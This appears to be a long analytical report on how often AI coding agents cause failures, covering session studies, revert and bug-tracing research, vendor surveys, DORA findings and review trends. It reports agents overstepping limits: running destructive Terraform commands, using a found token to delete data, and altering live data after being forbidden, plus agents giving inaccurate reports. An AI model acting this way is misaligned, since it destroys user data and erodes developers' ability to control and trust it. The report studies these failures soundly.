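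Constraint violations made up almost half of the episodes in command-line sessions, compared with about a third in code editors. Command-line agents tend to receive larger tasks, and their damage more often extended beyond the code to deployments and outside services. The two kinds of session also involved different agents and different work, so the interface itself may not explain these differences.

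In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. The two studies grade severity differently, but much of the gap between 0.07% and the issue trackers' 60% is probably because people are more likely to file a report when the damage is serious.

One of the 11 resembles the DataTalks.Club case. A developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the Terraform configuration of the service that stored user accounts. Terraform replaced the store, which destroyed the existing users' data. The agent then proposed another change that would have deleted the store again, and this time the developer caught it.

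The logs show how an episode ended in only 1,504 cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The study counts an episode only if a developer objected, so it leaves out most mistakes that an agent fixed first, as well as those that nobody noticed. The 3.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes overall.

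Tang and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion, that developers are containing the damage by watching closely, and that this will get harder as agents work longer without supervision. Close watching already fails for very fast commands, since nobody could have interrupted a deletion that took nine seconds. They also found that episodes per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports grew as a share of the remaining episodes.

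### Is it user error?

Amazon blamed "user error" after its agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment, and commentators have made similar arguments about these cases. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the DataTalks.Club loss to "improper supervision". The Daily WTF criticises PocketOS for where it kept the token, and Railway for giving the token so much power. The reasoning is that an agent can do only what someone has made possible, and that someone had made the damage possible in each case.

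This seems right about accountability. An agent cannot refund a customer or answer to a regulator, so a person or a company has to. Grigorev agrees. He wrote "This incident was my fault" and told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude.

The agent's permissions only partly explain what happened. They allowed thousands of actions, and the agent's choice of this one was also a contributing factor.

| Case | What people did | What the agent did on its own initiative |
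|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Turned off permission prompts, overruled the agent's advice and let the final command run | Put the production state file in the working folder and suggested the command |
| PocketOS | Kept a token with access to the whole account in a file | Looked for a token and chose deletion as the repair |
| SaaStr | Relied on a typed instruction to protect live data | Changed the data after being told not to |

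The defence is strongest for DataTalks.Club, where the user ignored good advice and saw that the agent was about to run the command. Even so, Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have run `terraform destroy` after unpacking that state file there. The agent had unpacked the file itself, so its record of the session contained the one fact that made the command dangerous, while Grigorev believed he was agreeing to remove some duplicates.

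Nobody at PocketOS approved the agent's change. Storing the token where the agent could find it was careless, or at least unlucky, since Crane says the company would never have kept it there if it had known what the token could do. Many, though not all, engineers who found such a token during a staging task would have asked before using it.

User error explains less of the SaaStr incident than of the others, because Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden the action. He can still be faulted for assuming that the agent would obey and for not knowing how the platform stored his data. Masad said the deletion should never have been possible, and did not blame user error.

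Blaming the agent alone is also a mistake, because it treats a rare bad choice as a freak event. Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, though this rate is very rough because a language model graded the severity and matched the experts' grade only 64% of the time. If the rate is about right, a developer who runs two sessions a day could work for more than two years without seeing such an episode, and would understandably put the first one down to a personal mistake. A company running 500 sessions a day would see one or two a week.

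## Do AI-authored changes fail more often than human ones?

The available studies disagree. AI-authored changes fail about 0.2 to 1.6 times as often as human ones, depending on the agent and on what counts as a failure. None of the studies measured production incidents.

The most useful measure would be the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a rollback or other urgent repair. A fair comparison would calculate it separately for AI-authored and human changes to similar code, which requires a company's incident records and reliable records of which changes AI wrote. Researchers who have only public code instead count reverts, bugs they can trace to a change, later repairs, or warnings from code-checking tools.

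Most of these studies also use the same public dataset, AIDev. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) opened on GitHub, nearly all between December 2024 and July 2025. When two studies of AIDev disagree, the most likely reason is that they selected or counted the changes differently.

### How to trace a bug to the change that introduced it

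Researchers usually start from the repair and work backwards. The standard method, SZZ, takes its name from its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a coding agent adds the rule to the checkout on 3 March. In June a customer who spent exactly £50 complains about a delivery charge, and an engineer corrects the code:

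```diff
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
      delivery = 0
```

SZZ then takes three steps:

1. Find the fix. A program searches commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash" and finds the engineer's commit, "Fix delivery charge on £50 orders".
2. See which existing lines the fix altered. Here it replaced one line, `if total > 50:`.
3. Find the commit that last wrote that line. Git's `blame` command gives the latest commit to touch each line of a file. Run on the version just before the fix, it returns the agent's commit of 3 March.

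SZZ correctly labels that commit "bug-inducing", but it could be wrong if the details were slightly different. If a colleague had renamed `total` to `order_total` in April, `blame` would return the harmless renaming. If the shop's rule had been "over £50" until May, the agent's line would have been right when it was written, but SZZ would still label the commit "bug-inducing". If the agent had left out a rule, the fix might only add lines, so there would be no old line to trace. The missing check in Cloudflare's OAuth library was an omission of this kind.

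The keyword search also makes mistakes. It misses a repair described as "Correct delivery rule" and matches "Fix typo in help page". Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that a search for "auth" also matches the "Co-authored-by" trailer on agents' commits, which produced a false difference between AI and human code.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used an SZZ program to identify commits that introduced bugs, and the program's errors are large. In a test the paper cites, only 39% of the commits the program flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of all the commits that had.

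Errors of this size can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 human changes introduce a bug and 150 of every 1,000 AI-authored ones do, a gap of 50%. The program would correctly flag 67 of the human changes and about 100 of the AI-authored ones. It would also wrongly flag about 105 human changes. If it wrongly flagged the same number of AI-authored ones, the totals would be 172 and 205, and the gap would appear to be only 19%.

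### How often do developers revert AI-authored changes?

Reverts are simpler to count, and two studies compare them. In their census of public repositories, Khosravani and Mockus compared three agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days.

| Study | Agent | AI-authored changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
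|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Kraishan | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| | Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |

In the census, developers reverted Claude Code commits 32% less often than human ones. They reverted commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often than human ones. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people use it more in new projects, where experiments are common. This only partly explains the difference, because the human commits came from the same projects and developers rarely reverted them.

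Kraishan's rates are several times higher because he counted any commit with a revert-style message that touched the pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, even if it undid a different change. His rates therefore include reverts of other people's work, especially when a pull request edits a busy file.

This matters most for OpenAI's Codex, which appears to do twice as well as people. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories, which supplied only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The Codex figure covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human changes in the comparison. If those repositories were less active, their files would have had fewer reverts of any kind. The results for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot were statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

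### Do bugs trace back to agents more often?

Khosravani and Mockus also looked for bugs, using a shortcut they call an SZZ ratio. For each bug fix written by a human, they checked whether an AI had written the commit immediately before it in the same file. They then divided the AI share of those preceding commits by the AI share of all commits in the project. For example, an agent that wrote 30% of a project's commits but only 10% of those just before a bug fix would have a ratio of 0.33. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, so all three agents' commits preceded bug fixes less often than their share of all commits would predict.

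The shortcut doesn't check which lines the fix altered, so it can pick an unrelated commit. In the delivery example, the commit just before the fix might have added a payment method 40 lines further down. Khosravani and Mockus compared the shortcut with line-by-line tracing on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed on whether the author was an AI or a person 99% of the time. But line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an AI, so labeling every case "human" would have matched it about as often. They call the ratio their weakest evidence on quality because the archive lacks many recent commits, often including the true previous one.

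Mazloomzadeh and colleagues ran the fuller SZZ method on 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects in AIDev. They split each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and drew the same number of AI and human pull requests from each, so that months when a project was busy or its contributors were careless wouldn't count against only one group.

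In all four periods, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and even then it was negligible (0.068 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). With four tests, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold even if there is no real difference. Because SZZ identifies bug-inducing commits imperfectly, the result is best read as no detectable difference.

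The agents' rate also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned the agents' weaknesses or that the agents had improved. The rate may also have fallen because people had less time to find bugs in later changes before data collection ended in November 2025.

### A newer study finds more repairs

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett also used AIDev but reached the opposite result in *Who Finishes the Job?* (September 2026). They looked for follow-up fixes, meaning later pull requests that repair a particular earlier one. A candidate had to be labeled a fix, merge in the same repository within 30 days, and edit at least one of the same files, excluding automatically generated files.

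Most candidate fixes were unrelated repairs or further work on the same feature. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716. A researcher later checked pairs the model had labelled genuine fixes and agreed with 90% of those labels, both for changes written by agents and for those written by people.

Over the same months, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of the human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the agents' true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. The gap was visible from the first day after merging.

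This is better evidence than the SZZ counts because a person, or a model whose accuracy the researchers had measured, checked that each repair concerned the earlier change. But the comparison accounts only for the repository, not for the kind or size of the task. It also provides little evidence about three of the five agents. In the months it covers, Cursor had only four merged pull requests, Copilot had no verified fixes, and Claude Code had very few pull requests of any kind. Nearly all the repaired agent changes must therefore have come from Codex and Devin.

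Working habits may explain part of the gap. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original change. Someone working with an agent can easily request a small correction as a separate pull request, while a person typing the code may include it in their next piece of work, where the study wouldn't find it. Frequent self-repair is also a problem for the census's SZZ ratio, which counts only human bug fixes and so misses bugs that an agent both introduced and fixed.

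Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes of the five agents (5.5%, measured over a longer period than the comparison with people), but Kraishan found that it had the lowest rate of reverts. Both can be true if developers tend to patch Codex's changes instead of undoing them. A ranking of agents by one kind of failure may therefore not hold for another.

Rahman and colleagues used a broader measure, how long merged code lasts before anyone changes it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests until the end of 2025. When every pull request counted equally, developers changed agents' lines at about 0.83 times the rate of human lines. When every line counted equally, so that a few huge pull requests dominated the result, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Developers also change code for reasons other than faults, and bug fixes made up 36% of the commits that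 altered agents' code and 33% of those that altered human code.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor?

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied whole projects instead of individual changes. They searched for Cursor settings files to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted the tool, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

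Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose a project had 100 static-analysis warnings before it adopted Cursor and 150 afterwards, while a similar project without Cursor went from 100 to 120. The first project gained 50 warnings, but about 20 of them would probably have appeared anyway, so the method attributes 30 to Cursor. This works only if warnings in the two projects would otherwise have changed in the same way. He et al. checked for differences in trend before adoption and found no significant ones.

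After projects adopted Cursor, warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow and rises when conditions and loops are nested. Both increases lasted, while a burst of extra output faded after two months. The increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited Cursor's settings wrote most of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused them.

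Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. In a second model that accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. For its size, the code had roughly as many warnings as before but was somewhat harder to follow.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. In the 117 projects that had already used an AI code editor, complexity rose even though the amount of new code did not detectably change, so code growth is a poor explanation for the increase. However, complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, which suggests they differed in other ways from the projects they were matched with.

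These results are consistent with the studies that found few reverts or bugs, because a project can accumulate warnings and become harder to understand without any one change failing. Complexity may make later mistakes more likely, but neither study measured that.

### Why do the results disagree?

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and this alone can create or hide a difference in failure rates. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most often worked on documentation, dependency updates and tests. Suppose that 0.1% of documentation changes and 5% of checkout changes fail, whoever writes them. If documentation makes up 80% of the agent's changes and 40% of the engineers', and the rest are checkout changes, about 1.1% of the agent's changes will fail compared with 3.0% of the engineers', even though the agent is no better at either task.

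The mix of tasks also depends on whether researchers sample pull requests or direct commits. According to Khosravani and Mockus, new features make up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. Studies of pull requests and studies of commits can therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent.

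The size of changes also affects the comparison. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. A change almost ten times as large has more room for mistakes, but it may also replace several smaller changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which examined 1,210 bug-fixing pull requests by agents, found that differences between agents in the number of code-quality issues largely disappeared after adjusting for size. Counting issues per change makes an agent that writes large pull requests look worse than counting them per line does.

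Counting every bug found up to a fixed date also makes AI-authored code look safer, because that code is newer on average and its bugs have had less time to appear. Following every change for the same 30 or 90 days is fairer, but it misses slow failures. Microsoft's gateway update ran for more than three months before it contributed to the November 2026 outage, so it would have counted as a success in either window.

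Unlabelled AI work in the human group or human work in the AI group can hide a real difference. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67%, the agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person made all the substantive changes in 6%. Such mixing is unlikely to reverse a difference, though, unless the unlabelled AI work is very different from the labelled AI work.

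Another limitation is that most of the projects studied are open-source projects on GitHub, and many are libraries or tools with no live service. A company may catch more faults through compulsory tests and staged rollouts, but it also has customers, stored data and heavy traffic that can turn a small fault into an outage. Most of the AI-authored changes date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The studies are therefore better evidence of how those agents performed in public projects than of how an agent would perform at a company today.

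Finally, the measured outcomes, such as reverts and follow-up fixes, are not incidents. A team may revert a good change because its plans have changed, and a follow-up fix may only correct the colour of a button, but each counts the same as a repair after a six-hour outage. Some of the worst incidents wouldn't count at all. Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database by running a command on a live system, so there was no faulty commit for SZZ to find or for anyone to revert.

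### Risk per change and total risk

Even a reliable failure rate would answer only part of the question. If a company ships enough extra changes, its failures can increase even though each change has become safer. The figures in this table are an illustration, not measurements:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 300 |
| Chance that a change fails | 3% | 2% |
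| Failures per month | 3 | 6 |

If the change failure rate falls from 3% to 2% but there are three times as many changes, the number of failures doubles. A manager who looks only at the rate would see an improvement, while the engineers on call would have twice as many nights interrupted.

The same distinction between totals and rates applies to the Cursor study, where total warnings rose mainly because the projects had more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at one software company. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold because pull requests rose 1.8-fold, while the rates of reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat or fell slightly.

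Twice as many failures may be acceptable if the company also gets three times as many useful improvements and each failure is small, but not if the extra changes add little value or a single failure can delete customer data. Risk per change is more useful for deciding whether an agent should do a particular task, while total risk is more useful for deciding how many people should be on call. A company that triples its changes would have to cut the risk of each change by two thirds to keep the number of failures level.

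## What do vendor reports and industry surveys add?

Companies that sell engineering tools can ask customers about production incidents or count them directly. The academic studies did neither, so people often quote these companies' figures instead. The figures come from managers' survey answers, records from customers' systems (telemetry), and problems that a vendor's own tool finds in code. Nearly every company that publishes them also sells a remedy. The Next Web describes two such vendors' statistics as "self-serving but not necessarily wrong", so what each company asked or counted is worth checking.

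### Surveys of managers

Two separate surveys produced the figure of 81%. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports one by Undo, and the other is the basis of CloudBees' *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026). Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) has a higher figure, as does a New Relic survey covered by IT Brief UK. The figure in Aikido's *State of AI, Developers, & Security* (2026) is far lower. Each company asked about something slightly different:

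| Publisher | What it sells | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, via Stokel-Walker | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July and August 2026 | 81%: an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months |
| CloudBees | Software delivery tools | 213 technology leaders at large companies, published May 2026 | 81%: an increase in production issues attributable to AI-generated code |
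| New Relic, via IT Brief UK | Monitoring tools | Technology leaders | 82%: a production failure linked to AI-generated code in the past six months |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies, March 2026 | 89%: at least one AI-related production incident |
| Aikido | Security tools | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US | 20%: a "serious incident" linked to AI code |

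The word "serious" probably explains much of the gap between Aikido's figure and the others. An "incident" can be ten minutes of slow pages or a day without service, and respondents decide for themselves what to include. In Qodo's survey, the figure falls from 89% for any incident to one in four for a complete outage.

CloudBees' headline refers to "production failures", which is stronger than its survey finding that respondents reported an increase in "production issues". Of the respondents, 67% also reported a significant increase in the volume of code over the past year, which could by itself explain the increase in issues.

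Undo's figure covers incidents linked to the use of AI tools, so AI may not have written the faulty code in every case. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination, a confident but false statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause, which is a case of bad advice rather than a faulty change.

Many respondents to New Relic's survey probably counted mild problems as production failures. Only 19% reported no challenges with AI-generated code, and 82% reported a production failure. Taken literally, these figures would mean that almost everyone who had a challenge also had a failure.

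Senior leaders at large companies also tend to learn about incidents second-hand, and they rely on someone else's judgement of whether AI played a part. CloudBees gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points, which accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for respondents who were wrong about the cause.

### Why "81% had an incident" is not a failure rate

A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of changes that could have failed. Undo's respondents reported whether their organisation had at least one incident, and a company can reach that threshold with a few risky changes or a great many safe ones. In this hypothetical example, each row describes a group of identical companies whose changes fail independently of each other:

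| AI-authored changes per company in six months | Chance that a change causes an incident | Companies with at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 60 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 600 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 81% |

The changes in the first row are a hundred times as risky as those in the last, but a survey would find the same share of companies with at least one incident in all three groups. That share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that one change fails and *N* is the number of changes, so *p* can't be worked out from the share alone.

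The share also tends to rise with the amount of AI-authored code. Albee (2026), writing for the testing company Sauce Labs, reports that 83% of organisations already deploy production code that is more than 10% AI-generated.

The other missing figure is the share of companies that had an incident linked to human-written code in the same six months. Among large companies it would probably be close to 100%, since almost all of them have some incidents and people still write some of their code. Neither that figure nor the 81% for AI code would show which kind of code is worse.

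### Lightrun's 43%

Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production, even after passing quality checks and tests on a copy of the system. The figure, which looks more like a failure rate, comes from a survey of 200 leaders of teams that release software and keep live systems running. Lightrun sells tools for debugging live systems.

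This figure has a denominator, but it is the respondents' own estimate, and few companies are likely to have records of which AI-authored changes somebody later debugged by hand. "Manual debugging" could also mean anything from a glance at a log to a night's work. In the open-source projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, fewer than 4% of agents' merged pull requests needed a follow-up fix. The settings differ, but a gap that large suggests the two figures measure different things.

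Lightrun also reports that 88% of organisations need two or three redeployments to publish a single AI-generated change. IT Brief UK instead describes these as the redeployments needed to confirm that an AI-generated *fix* works in production. The difference matters because a fix for a live fault is harder than an average change. The engineer may not yet know the cause and may be using the first redeployment partly to find it.

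### Telemetry from customers' systems

Telemetry doesn't depend on managers' memories because it comes from the systems where people write, review and release code. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) has the largest set of telemetry discussed here, with about two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software that gathers and analyses such data.

For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI tools with the two quarters when the most did. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters, which Faros describes as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merged pull request causes an incident. Total monthly incidents were only 57.9% higher.

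These figures are hard to reconcile. If they describe the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about 54% (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46). But Faros also reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would then have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36).

One possible explanation is that Faros calculated the percentage change for each team before combining the results. A team that goes from one incident in 200 pull requests to three in 150 has only two more incidents, but its ratio rises by 300%. A few teams like that can raise an average considerably. The measures may also come from different sets of companies, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six. The 57.9% figure is therefore a safer guide to what happened than the 242.7% figure.

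Pull requests also became 51.3% larger on average, and Faros leaves open whether their size accounts for the extra bugs and incidents. A rough calculation suggests it could: if incidents per pull request rose by 36% while pull requests grew by 51%, incidents per changed line fell by about 10%. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, also less than the growth in size. The averages may come from different teams, so these comparisons don't show that the code improved, but they do weaken Faros's conclusion that the problem lies in the quality of AI-written code.

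The Faros report compares periods of low and high AI use, rather than AI-authored changes with human ones. Anything else that changed between those periods, such as a growing customer base or more careful incident recording, therefore also affects the result. Faros says that agents acting without human initiation opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the data mostly cover changes made by people working with AI tools, both AI-assisted and AI-authored.

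Cortex, which sells software for cataloguing a company's services, has reported a smaller rise of 23.5% in incidents per pull request, closer to the 36% implied by Faros's other figures. Cortex's figure covers pull requests in general, so it can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effects of larger changes or busier teams.

More recent telemetry is less alarming. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the success rate on the main branch, the shared copy of the code, has recovered from a five-year low and that developers repair a broken main branch sooner than before. The newsletter also describes oversized changes and broken builds at the start of the year, which fits the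 data Faros analysed in March.

A failed run at CircleCI usually means that a check stopped a faulty change before it reached users, so the recovery is weak evidence about production. It is still a reason not to assume that figures from early 2026, including Faros's, apply to the end of the year.

### Problems counted by a vendor's own tool

CodeRabbit compared AI and human pull requests in open-source projects and reported 1.7 times as many issues in the AI code. The ratio was 2.25 for errors in algorithms and business logic, and 2.29 for mistakes in concurrency control, which keeps simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other. CodeRabbit at least compared AI code directly with human code, which the surveys and the Faros data do not.

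But these issues are problems that CodeRabbit's review tool flagged, not failures in production. Developers or reviewers may have fixed some of them before merging. The tool may also be better at recognising the mistakes that AI tends to make, which would raise the ratio even if AI and human code were equally faulty. The comparison is also per pull request, so the ratio would be higher if AI's changes were larger.

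CodeRabbit connects its result to a rise in internet outages during 2025. It cites counts by the monitoring service ThousandEyes, which rose from 1,382 in January to 2,110 in March before falling to 1,843 in May. It also cites the founder of the outage tracker IsDown, who has seen outages increase since 2022. That increase began before coding agents came into wide use, which weakens the argument. People discussing the founder's charts suggested offshoring and layoffs as other causes. None of the counts records who wrote the code that failed, so the only evidence connecting AI to the outages is that both have increased.

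### Google's DORA research

DORA, a Google research programme, popularised the change failure rate as a measure of software delivery. Its annual survey was larger than any of the vendors'. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected between 13 June and 21 July 2025, and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material.

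People who used AI more reported higher throughput, meaning their teams delivered more changes or delivered them faster. They also reported more delivery instability, which covers failed changes and unplanned releases to repair them. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as better throughput, "but often at the cost of stability if your foundation isn't solid".

The 2024 survey also associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to TechTarget. The two years' figures are not comparable, because in 2025 DORA switched to standardised effects, which express a difference as a fraction of the normal variation between respondents. For example, if teams' change failure rates average 10% and typically vary by 6 percentage points either way, a standardised effect of 0.1 would mean a rise from 10% to 10.6%.

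Lightrun restates the 2025 finding as code instability being "up almost 10%". If that figure comes from a standardised effect of nearly 0.1, Lightrun has misread it, because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation is not the same as 10% more failures.

#### Which practices changed the relationship?

DORA's main conclusion is that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, write that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. They add that teams gain more from AI when their systems are loosely coupled, so that one team can change and release its part without waiting for the others.

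Researchers look for such effects by checking whether the link between AI use and an outcome differs between groups. Suppose that heavy AI users report a change failure rate 4 percentage points higher than light users among teams that release large batches of code, but only 1 point higher among teams that release small batches. Small batches would then appear to weaken the link.

DORA eventually listed seven practices in its AI Capabilities Model. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, summarises the findings on several of them:

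| Practice | Reported effect when teams use AI |
|---|---|
| Small batches | Less friction and better product performance |
| Frequent commits and reliable rollbacks | A safety net when AI-generated code breaks something |
| A good internal platform, the shared tools for building and releasing software | A larger benefit to the organisation's performance |
| A clear policy on AI use | More effective developers and less friction |
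| Focus on users' needs | Better performance, where AI otherwise harms it |

Most of the outcomes in the table do not measure instability. A team can have less friction and a better product while just as many of its changes fail, so the table is stronger evidence that small batches are good practice than that they protect against incidents. Version control has the most obvious connection to production failures, because a reliable rollback shortens them.

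Faros reports that quality declined as much in organisations with mature practices as in the rest, and so disputes the idea that strong foundations protect a team. It argues that surveys capture how developers feel while telemetry captures what happens later. That criticism of surveys is reasonable, but Faros's evidence about mature practices is hard to judge because its headline results give one percentage for all teams together instead of separate figures for strong and weak ones. Its finding may also be compatible with the idea it disputes, if good practices improve a company's overall results without preventing the extra incidents.

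#### What can a survey association support?

DORA's data indicate that heavier AI users tended to report more instability in mid-2025. The 2024 data pointed in the same direction using a different measure, so the result is unlikely to come only from how one year's questions were written. The data are also evidence against the claim that AI was making delivery more stable across the industry at that time.

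The survey findings don't show that AI caused the instability. A company under pressure to ship may adopt AI heavily and also skip tests, and a team with an unstable system may turn to AI for help with repairs. Statistical adjustments can account for differences that the survey recorded, such as company size, but not for those it missed. The same limit applies to findings about practices such as working in small batches, because teams that work this way may also have more experienced engineers.

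DORA also could not compare AI users with non-users very well. In the first version of the report, 95% of respondents relied on AI (later accounts give 90%), so the comparison is mainly between heavier and lighter use. Respondents described their team's work as a whole, so the survey provides no separate failure rate for AI-authored changes.

*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced around the start of September that it would not run its annual survey this year and would rely more on interviews and observation. DORA's main publication of 2026 is a May report on the return on investment from AI. According to *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), that report predicts that productivity will dip for one to three months before output climbs, and it repeats the warning about weak foundations. The newest DORA survey data on instability therefore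 predate the rapid growth of coding agents in 2026.

Google sells AI coding tools and cloud services, so Circei, who runs an engineering analytics company, is too generous in regretting the loss of a benchmark from "a party with no product to sell you". But the instability finding is more credible than a similar one from a company selling a product to reduce instability, because it is awkward for Google.

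### What do DORA and the vendors agree on?

DORA and most of the vendors agree that AI increases the amount of code and that this strains the later stages of delivery. CloudBees' respondents reported more code and more production issues, and Faros recorded more pull requests and more incidents. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), from another analytics vendor, describes concerns about pull request size and failure rates. Agreement among a relatively independent survey, telemetry and managers' impressions is better evidence than any of them alone, though all three could reflect the same growth in code volume.

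Vendor reports and industry surveys conflict on whether software reaches users faster with AI. DORA's respondents reported higher throughput, but 79% of Undo's respondents said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, and CircleCI found that most teams were not shipping faster. Deployment frequency fell by about 11% in the roughly 10% of Faros's data that recorded deployments.

Only vendors claim that incidents per pull request have tripled, that 43% of AI-generated code needs debugging in production, or that AI code has 1.7 times as many issues as human code. They tend to place the main problem at the stage of development that their own product serves. Undo emphasises the time engineers spend debugging, Lightrun wants better information from live systems, and CodeRabbit recommends more resources for review. Faros argues against adding reviewers and wants AI tools to have better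 information when they write the code.

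## Why did code review miss the faults?

Surveys suggest that AI gives reviewers more code to read, but they provide little evidence about what reviewers do with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) provides much better evidence, drawn from 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. Over that period, people began to review a smaller share of the changes and comment on fewer of them, but reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common.

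### One company's review records

The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of PRs they merged within a year. He and colleagues used the AI tools' logs to find when each developer started using them. They then applied the same difference-in-differences method as the Cursor study, comparing these developers with other developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Because developers started at different times, the comparison helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of the target. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold.

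The review figures are company-wide trends without a comparison group, so they also reflect anything else that changed, such as the company's growing use of AI reviewers. Over the same period, the share of PRs the company labelled AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of PRs | Early-2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Early-2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
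| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| PRs with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The percentages don't show how much the totals changed. For every 1,000 PRs at the start there were 3,100 at the end, so the number with no human review rose from 110 to about 990. The number with a written comment also rose, from 390 to about 650, but this was only slightly more per reviewer. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment by the end. Most of the additional PRs therefore got a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show this.

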